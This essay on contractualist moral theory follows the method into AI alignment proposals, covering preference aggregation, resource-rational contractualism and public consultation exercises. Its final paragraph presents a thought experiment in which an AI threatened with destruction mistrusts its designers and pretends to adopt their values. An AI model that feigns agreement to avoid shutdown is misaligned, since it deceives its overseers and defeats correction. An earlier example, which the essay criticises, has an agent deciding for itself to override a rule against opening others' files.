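This answers part of the charge that theorists choose a description to get the result they want. Suppose a theorist accepts the equal-chance assumption and finds that the parties would then choose forced labour, but she is more confident that forced labour is wrong than that the assumption is right. She could simply add that the parties dislike forced labour, but then she would learn nothing from the agreement. She could instead follow Buchak, who offers an independent reason for having the parties give extra weight to bad outcomes. This change also affects other results, such as whether C gets a minimum, and she can check whether those are plausible too.

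Dworkin asks what the original position can contribute once Rawls's principles already fit our judgements. One answer is that our judgements do not settle every case. Most people are sure that slavery is wrong but unsure how large a guaranteed minimum should be, and a description of the original position that handles the clear cases well might guide them in the unclear ones. That guidance is reliable only to the extent that the unclear cases resemble the clear ones, and Rawls's best arguments about liberty turned out to be little help in setting the size of the minimum.

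Rawls's method lets us discard a firm moral judgement because it does not fit our principles, but an astronomer who discarded an observation because it did not fit a theory would be cheating. Dworkin thinks the method makes sense only if the moral theorist is like a judge rather than an astronomer. A judge looks for principles that justify most earlier decisions, and may set one aside because officials owe the public a consistent scheme. But the results then depend on which convictions a community shares and which theories it has compared. A community that felt sure slavery was just might reach an equilibrium that included it. Exposure to other theories and to the slaves' own objections would make this less likely, but the method does not guarantee that the community would change its mind.

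### Making a right valid or giving evidence for it

The claim that a person has a right because the parties would choose it is easily confused with the claim that their choice is evidence of a right she has for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds traces of the first, stronger claim in Rawls, who sometimes treated the original position like a fair lottery, in which any result is fair. It attributes the second, weaker claim to him as his considered view. On that view, the choice indicates which principles we can justify to one another, but their final support comes from reflective equilibrium.

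The result changes with how the agreement is described, which is a much greater threat to the stronger claim. Suppose two descriptions are equally good, but only one gives C a minimum. If agreement makes rights valid, C both has and lacks a right to that minimum. The theorist can avoid this contradiction by finding a reason to favour one description, but that reason would then be at least part of what makes the right valid.

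If the agreement is only evidence of what rights people have, different versions of the contract can give conflicting results without implying that people have conflicting rights. The conflict makes us less certain which rights they have, just as different readings from three thermometers would make us less certain of a room's temperature. If we can tell which versions are unreliable, their results don't cast doubt on the reliable ones.

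Scanlon's theory is closer to the stronger claim, because he thinks that failing his test is what makes an act wrong. Critics say that the theory assumes the moral facts it should explain, a charge already discussed, and that it supplies a reason nobody needs. In *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, Suikkanen (2005) defends Scanlon against both charges. To illustrate the second, if forced labour leaves C hungry and powerless, we seem to have enough reason to stop it without asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle permitting it. A contractualist can reply that C's hunger gives anyone a reason to help her but does not by itself explain why she can complain that someone has wronged her. A right is a claim on other people, so whether C has one seems to depend partly on what they can justify to her.

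### Parties who are too unlike us

Even as evidence, the agreement may mislead if the parties are too different from real people. In *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, Suikkanen illustrates the problem with the example of a shy chameleon that turns red whenever anyone looks at it. We cannot find out what colour it is when unobserved on its leaf by asking how it would look to an observer, because being observed changes its colour. A moral theory makes the same mistake, called the conditional fallacy, when the circumstances it imagines change the thing we wanted to know about.

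Suikkanen mainly criticises Nicholas Southwood's deliberative contractualism, which holds that right and wrong depend on the rules we would agree to live by if we were perfectly rational in deliberation. We would share information honestly, try to persuade one another while remaining open to persuasion, and examine our own attitudes. Suikkanen points out that such people would never settle a dispute by force, and would know this about one another. They would leave out a rule against coercion because they would not need it and a longer code takes more effort to teach. It would follow that coercion is not wrong, and C would lose her right against forced labour because the people choosing the rules would never coerce one another.

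Southwood answers in *Contractualism for Us As We Are* that even these people might want the rule. It could keep them from being tempted later, and it would express the value they place on persons, as a ban on torture does in a society where nobody tortures. Suikkanen had asked whose values such a rule would express. If they are ours, morality depends on what we happen to value, and if they belong to the perfectly rational parties, it is hard to see how we could know what they are.

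Southwood thinks a different case is more troubling. Perfect deliberators might agree to settle every dispute through long discussion among everyone concerned. Real people often lack the time and patience for this, and if they tried it, the loudest person might win. His remedy adapts an idea from the philosopher Michael Smith. A squash player with a terrible temper should not shake hands with an opponent who has just beaten her, because she would punch the opponent. A perfectly calm version of the player would shake hands herself, but she would advise the real one to cool off.

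The parties' agreement is hard to turn into advice for us, because people can decide only how they will live. Southwood therefore has the parties make conditional decisions, like someone who decides to cancel tennis if it rains. They agree on the rules they would live by if they had our characters and circumstances. Such parties have every reason to forbid coercion.

This may seem to demand too little of us. Suppose rich people ought to give 10 per cent of their income to people in desperate need, but almost none of them do. Parties who know this might settle for a rule requiring 2 per cent. Southwood replies by distinguishing what people will not do from what they would fail to do even after accepting a rule. Most rich people could give 10 per cent if they agreed to, so the parties can require it. By the same reasoning, C still has a claim to a minimum even if A refuses to pay for it.

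The parties can also agree on what people should do after breaking a rule, such as apologising after shouting at a spouse. Such rules would partly answer Mills's complaint that Rawls's parties do not provide for repairing past injustice.

Scanlon's test can go wrong in a similar way. If we compare moral codes by imagining that everyone has fully adopted them, nobody in those worlds needs to become a better person, so a liar who could improve by taking a course seems to have no duty to take it. Suikkanen would count the work of teaching a code as part of the code, and compare codes at the level of acceptance that this teaching would maintain. Both remedies make the society the parties choose for more realistic, while keeping the parties or their standards ideal.

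### Rights that survive many descriptions

A theorist who treats agreement as evidence can ask which rights each well-supported description supports, without having to prove that one description is best. A right supported by many reasonable descriptions has a stronger case than one that depends on a single description, because a mistake in one of them matters less.

Rawls's parties, bargainers who cannot use threats, and Scanlon's test all support C's right against forced labour, and Harsanyi's party rejects it only narrowly. C's claim to the highest minimum is less secure because it depends on very cautious parties or an unusual no-agreement point. Someone who cannot decide between Rawls and Scanlon can therefore be more confident in the right against forced labour than in the claim to the highest minimum.

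Support from several descriptions means more when they start from different ideas, as Gauthier's and Scanlon's do. Ten versions of Rawls's veil that differ only in detail are a bit like ten newspapers that have copied the same report. The theorist also needs moral judgement to exclude some descriptions, such as the agreement in which A and B dispose of C without asking her. So the objection that the result depends largely on the theorist's assumptions still applies. But the test lets the theorist rely on weaker assumptions, because ruling out a few bad descriptions is easier than showing that one of the others is correct.

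Descriptions can also share a mistake. Gauthier's bargainers and Rawls's parties both leave out people who can never work, because both theories treat justice as the terms among people who cooperate. If ten more theories started from the same idea, they would probably leave Sesha out too, but that would give us no more reason to think she has no rights.

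## Using hypothetical agreement to decide whose values govern AI systems

Contract theorists ask which rights people would agree to give one another. Some writers on AI use the same method to choose the principles an AI system should follow when the people it deals with disagree. If a principle stops a lending algorithm from counting an applicant's race against her, she has something like a claim, and whoever builds or runs the algorithm has the matching duty. Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting AI systems to act on suitable goals or values. They call proposals that base those values on agreement "contractualist", whether the parties are self-interested bargainers or people looking for terms they can justify to each other.

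### Copying preferences and adding them up

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, whether they come from one person or everyone.

A person's preferences change over time, and an assistant that tries to satisfy them may manipulate those preferences. The person may also have no settled preference between two careers, or may want to hurt someone, which a good assistant would refuse to help with. People who rate chatbot answers usually judge them by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than reporting what they personally want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that developers should aim openly at the standards of a good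 assistant, and that society should decide what those standards are.

Adding up everyone's preferences causes different problems. When developers pool many people's ratings, the training method works like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in each voter's ranking. Even if most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, this does not show that the chatbot should generate them. If most raters do not notice antisemitic tropes, a system that learns from their pooled ratings may well produce them.

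Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto, which they think Scanlon's contractualism could justify. This needs more argument, because Scanlon does not let anyone object to a principle on the grounds that it violates her rights. An author would have to explain how copying harms her, for example by reducing the income she lives on. She probably has a good case, since each reader loses only a free story, but its strength depends on how much she would lose.

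They also doubt that anyone could safely build a single system to maximise humanity's total satisfaction. It would give great power to whoever controlled it, and companies that answer to investors and governments have little incentive to make it impartial. People can reach more modest agreements, such as that self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, without agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

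A defender of aggregation could reply that such agreements are easy to reach because they leave the hard question open. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups agreed on a guaranteed minimum income but not on its size, which has to be set before an AI system can divide a budget.

In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process. They criticise two other targets for alignment: doing what people intend, and being helpful, honest and harmless. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* page, neither gives enough guidance to systems that deal with many parties in many settings. According to a talk abstract from the University of Oxford, neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about what is valuable.

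### Resource-rational contractualism

An AI system cannot gather people to reach an agreement every time it makes a decision, and working out what they would have agreed to takes time and computing power. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that systems use shortcuts, chosen for each decision according to how much accuracy it needs. The idea comes from research on how people make moral judgements.

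Levine and colleagues want to approximate an ideal agreement for mutual benefit. Each person expects to do better under this agreement than the best she could get without it, and nobody obtains her consent by deception, manipulation or coercion. The parties are rational and have perfect information and unlimited time. Levine and colleagues suggest measuring mutual benefit by the Nash product.

A system can save effort by simulating a negotiation or reusing the result of an earlier one, and by settling a whole class of cases at once. Combining these two approaches gives the following methods.

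| What the parties settle | Real people negotiate | The system simulates a negotiation | The system reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | The people affected, or a citizens' assembly, decide it | "Virtual bargaining": model each person's interests and work out what they would accept | Follow the most similar past case |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A public health body decides how to share scarce resources | Estimate how much weight each person would think a decision gave her | Apply fixed weights, such as equal ones |
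| A rule | A legislature debates it | "Universalisation": ask what would happen if everyone acted on it | Apply an existing rule |

The methods towards the bottom right use few resources but go wrong in unusual cases. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 pm, but someone invites all the affected neighbours to a New Year's Eve party and they agree it can run late. The ban stands in for an agreement that neighbours would usually make, but these neighbours have made a different one. A system that understood this could allow an exception.

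To choose between methods, a system weighs the expected benefit of each against its cost. Let x be the arrangement that method m leads to, Δuᵢ(x) the gain to person i, and C the cost of using the method. The system should choose the method with the highest expected value of

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x) − C

In one case that Levine and colleagues describe, an AI agent must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it cannot reach her. It can obey the rule against opening other people's files or simulate a negotiation between the user and the collaborator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value of each method is the product of the two people's gains minus the effort of deciding. Obeying the rule gives each person a gain of 1 and takes 0.1 of effort, so it is worth 0.9. Simulating takes 2 of effort. In an ordinary case, leaving the file alone is still the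 better outcome, so the product is 1. In an unusual case, opening the file would give them gains of 3 and 2, so the product is 6. If the chance that the case is unusual is p, simulating is worth 1 + 5p − 2 on average. The agent should therefore simulate only if p is above 38 per cent.

Unlike Nash's rule, this formula requires us to compare different people's utility. If we triple the collaborator's numbers, every product triples but the penalties for computing stay the same, so the agent should simulate whenever p is above about 13 per cent. Someone therefore has to decide how to weigh each person's units against those penalties. Levine and colleagues offer this formula as just one way to make their idea precise, and another might avoid the problem.

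They also tested the idea on language models, using 240 cases they wrote that an AI agent might face, half of them easy and half hard. They had developed their instructions for the models on another 130. In the easy cases, following a rule and simulating a negotiation lead to the same answer. In the hard ones, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules wrote little but often got the hard cases wrong. Models that simulated a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the most, even in easy cases. Models that first decided which method to use tended to be accurate while writing a moderate amount. Choosing a method first helped the smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini, the most.

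The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose the correct answers themselves, using the result of a simulated negotiation as the standard. The experiment shows that models can follow the method and save effort by choosing when to use it. It does not show that the collaborator would be happy that a machine opened her file because it imagined she would agree. A rule against opening other people's files exists partly to stop those who want to open them from deciding whether the owner would mind. Levine and colleagues include asking the people concerned among their methods, but they don't specify when a system should do so.

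### Four descriptions of the agreement

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to institutions as well as AI systems in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A user may want meaningful connection with other people, while the platform she uses counts daily users and its investors look at quarterly revenue. A system that does exactly what its operator wants can serve her badly. Edelman and colleagues want systems and institutions to use "thick" models of value, which record why people care about something as well as how they rank it. Their proposal relies on agreement mainly when AI agents interpret social norms or negotiate for people. The agents would look for terms each party could justify to the others.

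| Proposal | Parties | Menu | Conditions | No-agreement point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Everyone a decision affects | An action, a set of welfare weights or a rule | Rational bargaining with full information and no deception or coercion | Each person's best outside option |
| Gabriel and Keeling | People with different values whom AI systems affect | Principles for AI systems | A fair process whose results the parties can justify to one another | Seems to matter little if the process considers only people's claims |
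| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Everyone with a stake in a type of AI system | Norms for each role, such as assistant or driver | Fair and impartial agreement, preferably on terms nobody could reasonably reject | Each party runs its own AI system for its own goals |
| Edelman and colleagues | People and institutions, sometimes with AI agents negotiating for them | Values and norms that fit a thick model, and contracts based on them | Terms that each party can justify to the others | Lost gains or open conflict |

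Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain what happens if people fail to agree. If two families want different things from an assistant, each can have its own assistant, and little is lost. Disagreement is more dangerous when one party's system makes others much worse off, because the parties may then harm each other or the stronger may exploit the weaker. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people would at least agree on minimal safety standards to avoid the worst results.

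These proposals share several authors, so they support one another less than independent proposals would. Gabriel, Levine, Tan Zhi-Xuan and Matija Franklin all worked on both the resource-rational proposal and *Full-Stack Alignment*.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which actual legal contracts govern AI agents as well as people, and presents it as a way for companies to put contractualist alignment into practice. A court can enforce such a contract even if the agent isn't benevolent. But the people who sign it may not be the ones the agent affects.

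### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested how people choose principles for AI when they do not know which principle would benefit them. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three other players and an AI assistant. The other players were computer programs, though in most of the studies the researchers presented them as human. The four players had fields with different numbers of trees, and participants expected a bonus for each tree from their own field.

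Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could help the players who started with the worst fields, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those with the best fields. One group chose before learning which field they would have, while a control group already knew theirs.

The researchers recruited 2,508 people online for five studies, the first three of which were limited to people living in the United Kingdom. The odds ratios in the table compare participants behind the veil with the control group on the odds of choosing to help the worst off. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

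| Study | People recruited | Version | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task without a live game | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | 890 | The same task | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 891 | A live video game | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | 235 | The principles had only the labels "A" and "B" and a chart | No clear effect | – |

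In the two largest studies, which give the most reliable estimates, the veil more than doubled the odds. In the fifth study, participants saw a chart of the results without a description of each principle, and the veil had no clear effect, which suggests that the wording matters.

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some participants in study 2 would now have gained by switching principles. Among those who had chosen to help the worst off, 66 per cent of people who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of the control group. The veil had no such effect among those who had chosen the largest total harvest, where the figures were 29 per cent and 33 per cent. This is some evidence that people can stand by a choice they made in ignorance, but the extra round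 was hypothetical, so they lost nothing by doing so.

Weidinger and colleagues think fairness moved participants more than caution did. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5 per cent. But participants gave these explanations after choosing and seeing the result, so some may have described a cautious choice as a fair one. The veil also had an effect in study 4, where participants knew no other human would benefit. This is easier to explain by caution or habit than by concern for other players.

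The experiment also left out the option that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose, which was to guarantee a minimum and then maximise the average. Someone who wanted the assistant to do this had to choose between protecting the minimum and raising the average. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers also say they want to test other uses of AI and include other cultures.

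### Asking the public

*Who should make the rules that govern AI?*, a Nautilus article by the researchers behind the harvesting study, argues that everyone AI affects should have a say in its principles. It adds that collecting views from across the globe is hard and would have to be repeated as those views change. AI companies have made some limited attempts.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on an initial set of statements from the organisers and added their own. Researchers combined similar statements and rewrote them as principles, which Anthropic used to train an experimental model. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and was about as capable. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from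 this exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the list it used for its Claude 3 models. Edelman and colleagues criticise another of the public's statements, "The AI should be fun", because it gives a system so little guidance.

OpenAI reported a similar exercise in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible responses to difficult requests, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI changed some of the passages they disagreed with, but did not adopt every change their answers suggested.

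Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, with funding from OpenAI, tried to identify the values behind people's opinions using a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, which *Full-Stack Alignment* describes. A language model interviewed a representative sample of Americans about questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people who at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion came to focus on whether she could consult a trusted mentor, or relate the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one such value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements to find the values that the group considered wisest.

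Afterwards, 89 per cent of participants agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the interview may have changed what some people were asking for. Someone who thinks the Bible settles the question may not accept that her real concern is access to mentors. The researchers decided in advance what counts as a value, which excluded slogans but may also have excluded some sincere convictions.

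Both companies decided what to do with the answers from their exercises, so participants could give opinions but could not veto the result. Each party to a hypothetical agreement has a veto, but she can raise only the objections a theorist thinks of. Real participants can raise points the organisers had not considered.

Consultation also doesn't settle what to do when people reasonably disagree about morality. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's argument that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions neither give enough reason to believe that a controversial answer is right nor give a company the political authority to impose it. A company could instead defer to experts in ethics, who may notice consequences that the public misses. But experts disagree about morality too, and someone has to choose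 them. Baum and Steingrüber's *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the case for letting the people affected decide.

### Who controls the menu

Critics can object that AI developers decide what people may agree to. Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, had participants choose between two principles for an assistant that everyone would have whichever principle they chose. Participants could not choose to have no assistant, or one that someone else owned. Similarly, if a company consults people only about how its chatbot should answer medical questions, they cannot use the consultation to say that it should not answer them.

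A developer can partly address this by letting participants add options, as Anthropic did. Levine and colleagues suggest taking rules directly from democratic institutions, which would leave the company less control over the options. But a developer whose system operates in many countries would still have to choose whose laws to use, and legislatures have not decided many of the questions that AI systems face. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the public can negotiate general requirements without deciding every technical detail. That is reasonable as long as the public can also decide whether to allow a system at all.

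### Who can do without an agreement

Suppose a company and the residents of a town negotiate over an AI system. A loose rule would give the company 8 units of benefit and the residents 4, while a strict rule would give each side 6.

| Situation | No-agreement benefits of company, residents | Nash product, loose rule | Nash product, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company needs the residents' permission | 2, 2 | 12 | 16 |
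| The company can go ahead without permission | 5, 1 | 9 | 5 |

Parties who use Nash's rule choose the strict rule if the company needs permission and the loose one if it doesn't. An AI system that measures each person's gain against what they could get today without an agreement would therefore favour those who already have power, even if nobody threatens or deceives anyone during the negotiation.

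Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can use politics to change which agreements are possible. In the example, a law requiring permission would be enough. They also mention theories that start from a fair bargaining position, and prefer agreements that can be justified to each person. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest revising resource-rational contractualism around impartial deliberation, which could also reduce the influence of outside options.

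These remedies make it harder to claim, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do, that contractualist alignment works without unrealistic benevolence because all self-interested parties benefit. If the company can go ahead without permission, it gets 5 with no agreement and 6 under the strict rule, so it gains from either rule but prefers the loose one. If the strict rule gave it only 4, it would have no selfish reason to accept. Gauthier faced the same difficulty when he asked people to bargain as though they had never taken advantage of anyone. A government can force the company to comply, but then the rule depends on the government's power as well as the company's interests.

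### People who do not use the system

Many of the people an AI system affects never use it. Pedestrians have an interest in how self-driving cars brake, for example, and authors in what chatbots copy. A company can easily leave these people out when it consults its customers or trains a model on customer ratings. In the harvesting experiment, the assistant affected only the players, so participants never had to consider outsiders.

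Each of these proposals can include such people by choosing as parties the people the system affects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant refuses to harm others for its user's sake. Levine and colleagues' system could simulate the pedestrian's side of a negotiation without asking her. But it would have to guess what she wants, and its guesses would probably be worst for people who have left little data for it to learn from. Levine and colleagues allow a system to fill such gaps with reasonable assumptions, but these may suit a typical pedestrian and fail one who is blind. Asking blind pedestrians would help, though the developer first has to recognise that the system affects them.

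*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes including AI systems themselves among the parties to the agreement. In its thought experiment, a person wakes up as a highly intelligent being whose designers threaten to destroy it unless it adopts their values. The person would feel mistrust and might well pretend to agree. The paper concludes that alignment requires a contract that benefits both sides. People might have a practical reason to offer such a contract to an AI system that could otherwise deceive them, even if it has no interests of its own. But the system itself has a claim to those terms only if it has interests that matter morally, and the theorist must decide whether it does before including it among the parties.
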